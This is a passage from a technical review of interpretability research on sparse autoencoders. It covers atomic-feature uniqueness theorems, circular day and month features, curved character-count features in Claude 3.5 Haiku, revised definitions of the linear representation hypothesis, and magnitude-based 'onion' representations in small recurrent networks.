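### Atoms and uniqueness

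Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that true features exist and work out which latents should then agree. They call the true features atoms. Their postulate is

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector that a model produces for the text $x$. The matrix $A$ has $M$ columns of length one, the directions of the atoms, and $z(x)$ lists their strengths, which can't be negative. At most $K$ atoms are active on any input. The directions must also satisfy a lower restricted isometry property, which says that for some fixed $\gamma > 0$,

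$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

This condition prevents small groups of atoms from cancelling out. Suppose two different lists of strengths, each with at most $K$ atoms active, produced the same activation. Their difference would have at most $2K$ non-zero entries, and $A$ would map it to zero, which the condition rules out. An activation therefore determines which atoms are active and how strongly.

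The three rays in a plane satisfy the condition when one is active at a time, with $\gamma \approx 0.71$, but violate it when two may be active, because $f_1 + f_2 + f_3 = 0$. The 20 planted features that shared a plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment also violate it. The activations in that experiment were sparse sums of linear features, but the theory gives no reason to expect SAEs to recover the features individually. A network could thus have the sparse linear format without a unique dictionary.

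Theorem 1 compares the atomic dictionary with rivals that reproduce every activation exactly and also satisfy the isometry condition. A rival has $m$ entries, of which at most $k$ are active. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if any of these holds:

- It has the same size and the same limit on activity, $m = M$ and $k = K$.
- It uses fewer entries at a time, $k < K$.
- It is smaller and uses fewer than twice as many entries at a time, $m < M$ and $k < 2K$.

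If the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the only efficient dictionary is the atomic one, up to the order of its entries. Removing even one entry makes some inputs need at least twice as many active entries. For the three rays, if we allow negative coefficients, a dictionary with only $f_1$ and $f_2$ saves one entry but needs two active entries to produce $f_3$.

The case $K = 2$ shows the idea of the proof for rivals of the same size. Mixtures of atoms 1 and 2 fill a plane. The rival has only finitely many pairs of entries to cover that plane, so one pair must span it exactly. Another pair must span the plane of atoms 1 and 3. These planes meet in the line along atom 1, and the rival must have an entry on that line.

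The theorem requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together, with strengths that vary freely, but most sets of 32 features will never occur together in any real text. Uniqueness also fails when strengths are fixed, as Smith's coloured shapes show. If "red" and "square" always have strength one, a single entry for "red square" reproduces their sum exactly. The dictionary of nine combinations is then a legitimate rival to the dictionary of six features, because it needs one active entry instead of two.

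Peng and colleagues acknowledge that readers might take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the postulate. They proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, used AI to prove the final statements, and provide Lean checks of the results.

### The recovery principle

Theorem 1 is about dictionaries that make no errors. A real SAE makes errors and probably has fewer latents than the network has features, so it might learn latents that are compromises between features and match none of them.

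Peng and colleagues use a story to explain why this should not happen. Someone looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk, and has to describe the view with a small vocabulary and only a few words at a time. The invented word "sidewalktree" would cover the usual view in one word. But to describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second invented word, "nosidewalk", to remove the sidewalk. It is better to learn "tree" and "sidewalk", because that is also only two words and a tree on its own then takes one word to describe instead of two.

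The story shows only a tendency. If the tree and sidewalk appear together more than half the time, and the tree appears alone otherwise, the invented words give shorter descriptions on average. The theorem is about minimizing error with a limited number of active entries on each input, so it doesn't depend on average length.

To state it, let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and rank the atoms from the most to the least common. Let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms after the first $m$. Theorem 2, the recovery principle, says that an SAE with $m$ latents recovers every atom for which

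$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

The SAE recovers an atom when one of its latents has nearly the same direction as the atom and fires on nearly the same inputs. The theorem assumes that the SAE's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, that its limit on active latents equals the true $K$, and that no atom almost always appears with another. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the SAE recovers more of the common atoms. Small and large SAEs should therefore agree on common atoms and may disagree on rare ones.

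The guarantee is weak. If the frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, the guaranteed number of atoms grows with the square root of $m$, so multiplying the number of latents by 32 multiplies the guaranteed number of atoms by less than six. The constant $C$ is a bigger problem. It depends on $K$, though not on the size of the dictionary, and working through the proof with $K = 32$ gives a value above $10^{3000}$. Since $p_i$ is at most 1, the theorem then guarantees nothing unless the dictionary has room for practically every atom.

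Peng and colleagues note that their bound is not tight, and in simulations SAEs recovered far more than it guarantees. They planted 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time. In their main setting, about 94 to 96% of the latents in each smaller SAE had a counterpart with similar activity in every larger one. This problem was easier than the one most SAEs failed in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, because it had many more dimensions per active feature. The prediction that real SAEs will agree on many latents rests more on these simulations than on the theorem.

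Hierarchies need separate treatment because they violate the assumption that features occur apart. For example, a text about cats is always about pets. Theorem 3 shows that, for families of one parent and two children, a large enough SAE will have one latent that fires with the parent and one that fires with each child, but it does not guarantee the latents' directions. In the identity that explained absorption, a positive $\lambda$ subtracts some of the parent's direction from the child's without changing which inputs either latent fires on. Editing activations by adding the child's learned direction may therefore also weaken the parent.

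The theorem rules out absorption by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent. A negative $\lambda$ would then sometimes make the parent's coefficient negative, which an SAE does not allow. Experiments would have to show whether "lion" and "starts with L" vary this freely in a real network.

Theorem 3 suggests how splitting might reverse. An SAE with room for only one latent to cover pets, cats and dogs will learn a general pet latent. With room for two, it will learn "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent will fire on all pets. With room for three, and if two can be active at once, it can learn the three atoms (pet, cat and dog) separately. Peng and colleagues call the mixed latents molecules. They predict that parent latents lost in medium-sized SAEs will return in large ones.

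### Three predictions on two embedding models

The theory makes three predictions. Many latents in a small SAE should recur in all larger ones. SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Large SAEs should recover both parent features and their children.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which a search engine, for example, can use to compare texts. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million such vectors, and raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest.

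At 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions in the Gemini SAE and 69.4% in the Nemotron SAE had a match in all five larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues took the 0.7 matching threshold from Paulo and Belrose. The table adds results for two other sizes of the Gemini SAE and a comparison with a new random seed. In the last column, the smaller SAE also has 128 active latents.

| Latents (active) | Match with a new seed | Match at every larger size | Match at every larger size, 128 active |
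|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (32) | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 (32) | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 (64) | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

As SAEs grow, the share of latents that match across seeds falls, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose, who wrote that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. But the number of matching latents rises, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856, and the number that recur at every larger size rises from 303 to 15,881.

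The table also shows that a latent can recur across seeds without being an atom, so agreement across seeds is not enough to identify a feature. At 512 latents, at least 32% of the directions recurred with a new seed but not at every larger size. The theory can explain these directions as molecules, mixtures of atoms that a small SAE keeps learning because they give the lowest loss.

A threshold of 0.7 will also misclassify some molecules as atoms. An equal mixture of two perpendicular atoms has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ to each of them, which is just above the threshold. So a latent for "pet plus cat" in a small SAE would match a pure "cat" latent in a large one.

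Matching latents by when they fire is a useful check on this. Peng and colleagues counted two latents as a match if their activity had a correlation of at least 0.7, and found that 59.7% of Gemini latents and 66.4% of Nemotron latents recurred at every larger size. But a "pet plus cat" latent fires on the same texts as "cat", so it may pass this test too.

The test of the second prediction used SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on five collections of text, including one drawn from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Depending on the pair of collections, between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched. With principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%. PCA is a weak baseline, however. When two of its directions account for nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate both,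 so we shouldn't expect most PCA directions to recur.

Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs across the two embedding models. The models have different coordinates, so the comparison could cover only when latents fire, not their directions. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents, or 8%, matched at a correlation of 0.7. Because both SAEs learned from the same texts, some of this agreement may come from the topics of the texts rather than from how the networks represent them.

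Testing the third prediction requires known hierarchies. Peng and colleagues used the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,000 cities, and the biological classification of 123,000 species. For each category, they chose the latent and threshold that identified it best on half of the data and computed the F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

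An SAE with 131,072 latents has many more candidates for each category than one with 512, so its best latent would probably score higher even if atoms did not exist. The results also depended on how the researchers presented the data. No SAE of any size could reliably detect a city's continent until they put the city's name in a question about its continent.

The theory also makes a more distinctive prediction: general "parent" latents that disappear as a dictionary grows should return when it grows further. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for words starting with "a" fired on 88 to 99% of words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best one fired on 24 to 39% of them, and separate latents handled the three groups. With 131,072 latents, a general latent again fired on 93 to 98%.

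However, the largest SAE could use 128 latents at a time and the smaller ones only 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. This fits the explanation that too strict a limit on active latents causes splitting, and that relaxing the limit brings the parent back. The experiment therefore does not show that size alone brings parents back.

The decline in directional overlap has the same ambiguity. Among the latents for words starting with "a" and its two-letter prefixes, the median similarity between directions fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. We would expect this if molecules that share a parent separate into atoms, but the limit also rose from 64 to 128. Training a second SAE on the largest dictionary, as Leask and colleagues did with theirs, would test more directly whether its latents can still be decomposed.

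### What would have counted against the theory

Many latents recurred at every SAE size, and the number of recurring latents kept growing. In the SAEs with at least 16,384 latents, the more often a latent fired, the more likely it was to recur. The opposite of any of these results would have been damaging. The recurrence refutes the view that larger SAEs merely split the latents of smaller ones into narrower ones, because few latents would then have recurred at every size.

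The theory sets no minimum percentage, so it is hard to say how low the 70% could have been before it counted as a failure. The results are also evidence for atoms only to the extent that they would be unlikely without them. Almost any learning method will find common patterns more reliably than rare ones, because it sees more examples of them. A clustering algorithm might also find many of the same large clusters in two sets of texts, even if the vectors were not sums of atoms. Peng and colleagues used clustering to compare how common the groups are at each size, and found that clusters simply get smaller, but they did not use it as a baseline for matching directions. Artificial vectors with realistic correlations and no sparse features would be another good baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2 comes closest to such a control, but it tests agreement across seeds, not sizes.

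The requirement of "appropriate" sparsity also makes the theory harder to falsify. The recovery principle assumes that the SAE's limit on active latents equals the true $K$, which nobody knows, so if latents had failed to recur, a defender could have said that the limit was wrong. The experiments with 128 active latents weaken that defense. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 at 4,096 latents lowered persistence from 72.6 to 58.7% in the Gemini SAE and from 69.4 to 63.6% in the Nemotron SAE. Since persistence stayed above half after a fourfold change, a much worse result could hardly be blamed on a slightly wrong limit. The limit matters much more for hierarchies, as the disappearance of the dip in parent recovery shows.

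Peng and colleagues also use the requirement to make a new prediction about Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. These SAEs contained clusters of similar directions, such as those for the Golden Gate Bridge and other places in San Francisco. According to the theory, the SAEs allowed too few active latents, and the clusters should break up if researchers relax the limit. Whether choosing a better sparsity is a legitimate way to rescue the hypothesis depends on whether such predictions hold.

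The unmatched latents are harder to explain. In the Gemini SAE with 32,768 latents, 45% had no match after a change of seed. The recovery principle allows this because it guarantees recovery only for common atoms. Results from larger SAEs don't fit the simplest explanation, which is that each SAE has room for only some of the rare atoms and learns a different selection. If that were so, SAEs with two and four times as many latents should contain more of these atoms than a second SAE of the same size. Only 48.5% of the latents recurred in both larger SAEs, compared with 54.5% in the same-size SAE with a new seed.

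This is only mild evidence against the explanation, because a latent had to match in both larger SAEs and those SAEs had a different limit on activity. But giving the smaller SAE the same limit lowered the figure to 39.3%. Some unmatched latents may be molecules or artefacts of training. Others may be arbitrary directions within a shared subspace, as Gerasimov and colleagues propose. That subspace could contain either several crowded linear features or a single multidimensional one.

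Another limitation is that the results bear only on the claim about format, not the claim about computation, because the SAEs were trained on each embedding model's final output, which no later layer reads. Researchers can test whether this output is a sparse sum of recurring directions, but they cannot change a direction and observe its effect on the network's later computation. Peng and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on the internal activations of language models.

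## Circular and curved features

Several SAE latents that lie in the same plane may be separate features packed together, or pieces of one feature that needs two dimensions. The best-known candidate for a two-dimensional feature is the day of the week. In May 2024, Engels, Liao and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that language models arrange the days in a circle and use that circle to calculate. They presented this as a challenge to the linear representation hypothesis, which they took to mean that all representations are one-dimensional lines. After a dispute over what "linear" means, they retitled the paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* for its final version, published at a conference in 2025.

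### When a feature needs two dimensions

Points that spread over a plane don't always form a two-dimensional feature. A model might store a city's latitude along one direction and its longitude along another, but if the two vary independently, they are better described as two features. A model might also give each breed of dog its own direction. Together those directions span many dimensions, but they are better described as separate features because only one is in use at a time.

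The definition that Engels and colleagues proposed rules out both cases. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, $a$ and $b$, whose probability distribution satisfies either of these conditions:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b), \quad 0<w<1 .$$

Under the first condition, the parts are independent, as with latitude and longitude. Under the second, $b$ is exactly zero on a share $w$ of the inputs, and the remaining inputs occupy a separate region. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes either condition hold.

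Data spread evenly around a circle is irreducible. For any rotation of the axes, the horizontal coordinate determines the vertical one up to its sign, so the two are never independent. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so no line contains a positive share of the data.

Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. Their separability index is the smallest amount of information, in bits, that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a thin band around a line. The band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line. An irreducible feature should score high on separability and low on mixture.

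In GPT-2, the days of the week scored 0.95 bits on separability and had a mixture index of 0.475. Typical groups of latents in that model looked more reducible on both tests. Most scored below 0.2 bits on separability, according to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, and their mixture index was usually higher than that of the days. Still, an evenly filled circle would have a mixture index of only about 0.22. The days score higher partly because their activations gather around seven points and leave most of the circle empty. Taken literally, the definition would even classify seven isolated points as a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains part of the data.

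It therefore matters whether the positions between the days represent anything. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B, an open language model, phrases such as "very early on Tuesday", the activations moved from Tuesday's usual position towards Monday. Phrases such as "very late on Tuesday" moved them towards Wednesday. The model also places "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. If the model represented the days with seven unrelated features, we would have no reason to expect the positions between them to be meaningful.

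### How a search through SAE latents found the circles

Engels and colleagues found the circles with SAEs, even though each SAE latent has only one direction. They reasoned that an SAE with two latents for a circle would need both for nearly every point. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so a large SAE should learn many latents in the same plane, each covering a small part of the circle. Neighbouring latents would have similar directions, so a clustering algorithm could group them.

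Engels et al. first tested their clustering method on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, and it recovered both almost exactly. They then divided about 25,000 sparse autoencoder latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they reconstructed activations from its latents alone and plotted the result. They inspected about 500 clusters and found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year, and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found days and months again, but no other clear case.

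The order of the points is strong evidence that these arrangements are not accidental. Seven days placed at random around a circle would be in calendar order one time in 360, and twelve months one time in about 20 million.

Engels and colleagues found few circles and could not tell whether multidimensional features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their clustering missed them. When they ranked the GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two indices, the clusters for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th. Many of the other high-scoring clusters had no obvious interpretation.

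### Whether the models calculate with the circle

A circle is a convenient way to store days of the week because adding days becomes rotation. Moving forward by $\beta$ days means turning by $2\pi\beta/7$, and Sunday leads back to Monday without a special rule. To test whether models use such a circle, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" for every combination of seven days and seven durations, and wrote similar prompts about months of the year.

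| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has circles in its activations for both days and months, but it did about as well as guessing when calculating with them. A circle in the activations therefore doesn't prove that the model can use it to calculate.

For the two larger models, the researchers intervened on the activation at the day's token. They reduced it to its five main directions and trained a linear probe to map each day $\alpha$, numbered from 0 to 6, to its place on a circle:

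$$c(\alpha) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right).$$

They then replaced the original day's point with another day's point and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. This removed other traces of the original day, so only two numbers carried information about the new day. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The edit usually worked better than replacing all five main directions and leaving the rest alone. These results come from 294 edits on weekdays and 1,584 on months for each model.

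Editing the plane that the SAE search had found in Mistral also worked. In layer 8, the edit made the new answer score an average of 2.01 logits higher than the old one, or odds of about 7 to 1. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. A plane fitted directly to the task did somewhat better, with 2.58 logits, or about 13 to 1. But when the researchers applied both planes to layer 6, the SAE plane still gave 2.32 logits, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. The SAE may have found a more stable part of the model's representation.

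The interventions show that two dimensions contain the information about the day that the model uses. They don't by themselves rule out seven one-dimensional features, one for each day, lying in the same plane. The features for neighbouring days would overlap heavily, with a cosine similarity of 0.62, but a threshold could still separate them if only one was active.

Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions across the plane, including some where no real activation lies. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, which fits a circle better than seven arbitrary features. However, the model could only answer with the name of a day, so the test does not show that it uses times between days.

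In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activations of Llama 3.1 8B gradually from one value of a concept to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the corresponding answers changed smoothly. This is weak evidence for a continuous feature, because gradually replacing one separate direction with another could have the same effect.

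### How a wide dictionary hides a circle

Reconstruction error is a poor way to detect a circle. Suppose activations fill a circle of radius one and a dictionary has $m$ evenly spaced directions in its plane, of which one may be active at a time. If an activation lies at an angle $\phi$ from the nearest direction, the best coefficient is $\cos\phi$ and the remaining error has length $\sin\phi$. Neighbouring directions are $2\pi/m$ apart, so the nearest one is never more than $\pi/m$ away. The worst relative error is therefore

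$$\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{m}\right),$$

and the average share of variance left unexplained, as in the earlier example of a plane without special directions, is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{m}{4\pi}\sin\left(\frac{2\pi}{m}\right) \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3m^2} \quad \text{for large } m.$$

| Directions | Worst relative error | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 29% |
| 12 | 0.26 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.03% |

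With 100 directions, the reconstruction is nearly perfect, but the dictionary contains 100 separate entries with no information about their order or whether they belong to one object. A researcher who looked only at explained variance would count this as a success for one-dimensional features.

If two dictionary entries may be active together, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart are enough to reproduce the circle exactly, because every point lies between two of them and is a non-negative combination of those two. This remains true if all three are rotated by the same angle, so all of these dictionaries fit the data equally well. When Engels and colleagues trained SAEs with ten latents on a circle, different seeds placed the latents at different angles. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows the same tiling with 4, 8 and 24 latents,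 each of which fires on its own arc.

Tiling needs many more directions when a feature has more dimensions. To keep the worst error below 5% with one active direction, a circle needs 63 directions, while a sphere needs at least 1,600, so a few curved features could use up much of a dictionary. But the error on each curved feature keeps falling as the dictionary grows, so tiling alone can't explain reconstruction error that does not shrink.

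Researchers call curved shapes of this kind feature manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways an SAE can represent one. It can capture the manifold with a small group of latents that span the space around it and fire together on every point, or it can tile the manifold with latents that each respond to one region. They call the state in between dilution, in which many partly redundant latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

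They tested this on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes, and then on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, they trained five SAE designs and analyzed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. To reconstruct a manifold well, these SAEs needed many more latents than it had dimensions, so they were in the diluted state. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and fired once every ten years, while others followed the decade. Each of these latents is easy to mistake for a separate feature.

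Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved features explain several failures of SAEs, including their instability across seeds and the weak effect of steering with single latents. The explanation is plausible for latents that share a plane. But SAEs also failed on planted features that were all one-dimensional, so these failures can occur without curvature.

Their results also cast doubt on the method that found the first circles. They compared several ways of grouping nine latents from three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature). Two measures of which latents fire together separated the groups, but similarity of direction did not. For example, two latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, although they belong to the same feature. The test was small, but if the result holds more widely, the 2024 search could have missed many curved features.

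### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the most detailed case of a network computing with a curved feature. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare this count with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, so it has to compute the line's length from them.

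Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5% of the variation. This score doesn't show that the count is one-dimensional, because a curve that climbs steadily can produce it too, just as height predicts how far someone has walked up a spiral staircase.

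A dictionary with ten million latents used ten of them to represent the same curve. One fired when the line had about 35 to 55 characters, another when it had about 45 to 65, and so on. Usually two were active at a time, and their relative strengths determined the position between them. The reconstructed curve followed the real one closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

To check that the model uses this curve, the researchers removed the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. They also replaced the part of the activation inside the subspace, for a line with 42 characters, with its average for a different character count. This alone changed whether the model broke the line.

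The comparison with line width shows why one dimension would not be enough. It takes place in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying their activations through a fixed matrix $M$. Suppose the model stored the count $i$ as $i\,u$ and the line width $k$ as $k\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ are fixed directions. The score would be

$$(i\,u)^{\top} M\,(k\,v) = i\,k\,(u^{\top} M v),$$

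which grows or shrinks steadily with $i$ and has no peak when the count approaches the width. If the model instead places both numbers on a circle, at angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_k$, the matrix can rotate one of them by an angle $\omega$ and give

$$\cos(\theta_i - \theta_k + \omega).$$

This score peaks when the count is a certain distance below the width, whatever the width is.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the actual curves. Before the rotation, the probe directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After it, they were almost perfectly aligned, with a small offset. Several heads used different offsets because a single head couldn't separate all the distances. One head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and the others distinguished the two.

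This is stronger evidence than the experiments on days, because it explains what the extra dimensions do. Still, Gurnee and colleagues describe the ten latents and the curve as two views of the same mechanism, and they found the curve by first noticing the latents. Describing the mechanism with latents carries what they call a "complexity tax", because a single rotation appears as many interactions between separate latents. The geometric description is simpler, but finding it took a lot of work and required a quantity they could name and measure in advance.

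A follow-up to the Claude work, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, found that open models also have latents whose activations rise and fall with position in the line. Automatically generated descriptions of these latents often missed their role in counting, which suggests that some latents look uninterpretable only because researchers examine them one at a time.

### What the revised definition still forbids

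Olah responded to the first version of the work on circles in a July 2024 note for Anthropic. His definition of linearity kept addition and scaling but dropped the requirement that features be one-dimensional. He admitted that his group's earlier definition had confused one-dimensionality with mathematical linearity. In 2022, the group had promised an appendix extending the definition to multidimensional features, but never published it. Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction. In the final version of their paper, they describe their circles as linear because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and as non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

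The corresponding formula replaces each feature's direction with a small subspace:

$$x = \sum_i V_i\, f_i .$$

Here $f_i$ is a short list of coordinates, such as a point on a circle, and the columns of the matrix $V_i$ span its subspace of the activation space. Only a few features are active at once, and different subspaces are nearly perpendicular. Superposition remains possible, since Engels and colleagues prove that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the dimension of the activations. However, if features have up to $D$ dimensions, the exponent in their guarantee is smaller by a factor of $D^2$, so fewer features are guaranteed to fit.

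Multidimensional features must also follow the scaling rule. On Olah's account, every point of a feature lies on a ray from zero, and moving along the ray changes only the feature's strength, so its meaning can change only when the angle changes. A circle around zero and a cone both meet this requirement. The day and month features in GPT-2 are roughly cones, with one direction representing intensity and two others containing the circle.

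A circle does not fit the definition if its centre is away from zero in the circle's own plane. If the circle has radius 1 and its centre is at a distance of 2 from zero, the ray from zero through the centre crosses the circle at distances 1 and 3. If Monday were at the first crossing and Thursday near the second, tripling the strength of Monday would roughly turn it into Thursday. The definition allows the zero point to be shifted by a constant, but only to where the activation lies when the text mentions no day, which a researcher can check.

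The revised definition also rules out a spiral on which a weak Monday points in the same direction as a strong Tuesday. Because features must add, it rules out a vector for "red" that changes with the shape that is red. The revised hypothesis can therefore still be falsified. Researchers have since reported small recurrent networks that break the scaling rule by using a vector's length to store an item's position.

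Mistral's circle passed a partial test of the same rule. The model's answers depended mainly on the angle of the edited point, and it did not treat different distances from the centre as different days. The test covered one layer and four durations, and it did not check whether distance tracks the strength of the feature.

Circular features falsified the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Writing a circle as a sum of one-dimensional parts, $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$, does not make those parts independent features. Their coefficients depend on each other, any other pair of perpendicular axes would work as well, and the attention heads in Claude rotate the parts together. Lewis Smith counted such cases as evidence against independent one-dimensional features, though he thought defenders of the strong feature hypothesis might fit them in "by adding a lot of epicycles".

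That judgement seems right, but it does not settle whether the strong hypothesis is true in its original form, which concerned "the vast majority" of features. Three circles in about 500 clusters do not refute a claim about a majority. Bhalla and colleagues also found curves, but they deliberately chose concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature and colour, so their results do not refute it either. Nobody has measured what share of a model's features are curved.

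It was reasonable to drop the claim that features are one-dimensional, because the evidence contradicted it and the two remaining claims could still be proven false. But this made the hypothesis easier to satisfy. With no limit on the number of dimensions in a feature, the entire activation space would count as one feature, so the hypothesis now needs a stated limit on that number as well as sparsity.

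Further revisions could weaken the hypothesis more. Bhalla and colleagues analyze a model in which an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds. They chose the model for convenience and do not claim that networks satisfy it. It keeps addition but does not require a manifold to shrink along rays to zero. A feature whose meaning changed with its length is a counterexample under Olah's definition, but under this model it could be one more manifold.

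## Features stored by magnitude in recurrent networks

The main evidence that a network can violate Olah's scaling rule comes from small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained networks to repeat a list of symbols. The smallest networks encoded each symbol's position in the list by the magnitude of its vector. The researchers presented this as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis.

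### The repetition task

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, as its memory. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the hidden state $h$ by

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t .$$

Here $u_t$ is new content computed from the current token and the previous state. The gate $z_t$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much new content enters each coordinate, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

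Each sequence had one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols. After a marker, the network had to repeat the tokens in order, using each output as its next input. All information about the sequence therefore had to pass through the hidden state at the marker.

If that state has a linear format, each position in the sequence should have its own subspace. To test this, the researchers learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then copied the coordinates for some positions from one sequence's state into another's. If the subspaces were right, the network would output the second sequence with the tokens at those positions replaced by the first sequence's. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

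Both linear edits failed on the smallest networks, but the gates offered a clue. In the network with 1,024 units, different coordinates closed sharply at different positions, which froze each token in its own part of the state. In the network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. The researchers therefore tried to replace the token at position $j$ by

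$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}),$$

where $e$ is a learned vector for each token and $s_j$ is a scale that depends only on the position. The scale had to follow a formula with an exponential and a linear term.

The table gives the percentage of sequences that were correct. The last column is for a linear probe trained to decode the whole sequence from the hidden state.

| Hidden units | Repetition without edits | Edit: position subspaces | Edit: pair subspaces | Edit: scaled token vectors | Linear probe |
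|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 | 1 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 | 1 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 | 31 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 | 89 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 | 97 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 |

The scaled edit also worked on large networks that have separate subspaces, so its success alone is not evidence that a network stores position by scale. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the formula can imitate sharp gates by combining different rates of decay across coordinates. For the small networks, the evidence is that the scaled edit worked where the linear edits failed. At 64 units, the scaled edit succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 1% for the pair edit, which also changed one token at a time. With the learned scaling switched off, the scaled edit's success rate was only 21%.

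The researchers call these codes onion representations because a probe has to peel off the token with the largest magnitude before it can read the next. On the 64-unit networks, a probe that did this decoded 97% of sequences, while an ordinary non-linear probe that tried to read all positions at once decoded 4%.

### A two-token example

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model in which each token enters at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. Let the vector for A be $(1, 0)$ and the vector for B be $(0, 1)$. The state after two tokens is

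$$h = e_{\text{first}} + 0.4\, e_{\text{second}} .$$

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| A A | (1.4, 0) |
| A B | (1, 0.4) |
| B A | (0.4, 1) |
| B B | (0, 1.4) |

To read the state $(1, 0.4)$, the network picks the token with the larger coordinate, A. It then subtracts A's vector, leaving $(0, 0.4)$, and reads B. This also works for longer sequences, because $0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + \dots$ never exceeds 0.67, so the later tokens together can't outweigh the current one.

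The part of the state that lies along A has length 0.4 if A came second, 1 if A came first, and 1.4 if A came both first and second. Making the vector 2.5 times as long therefore changes "A came second" into "A came first", whereas under "intensity as scaling" it would make the same feature stronger. The length determines which feature is present, and nothing in the state expresses how strongly it is present.

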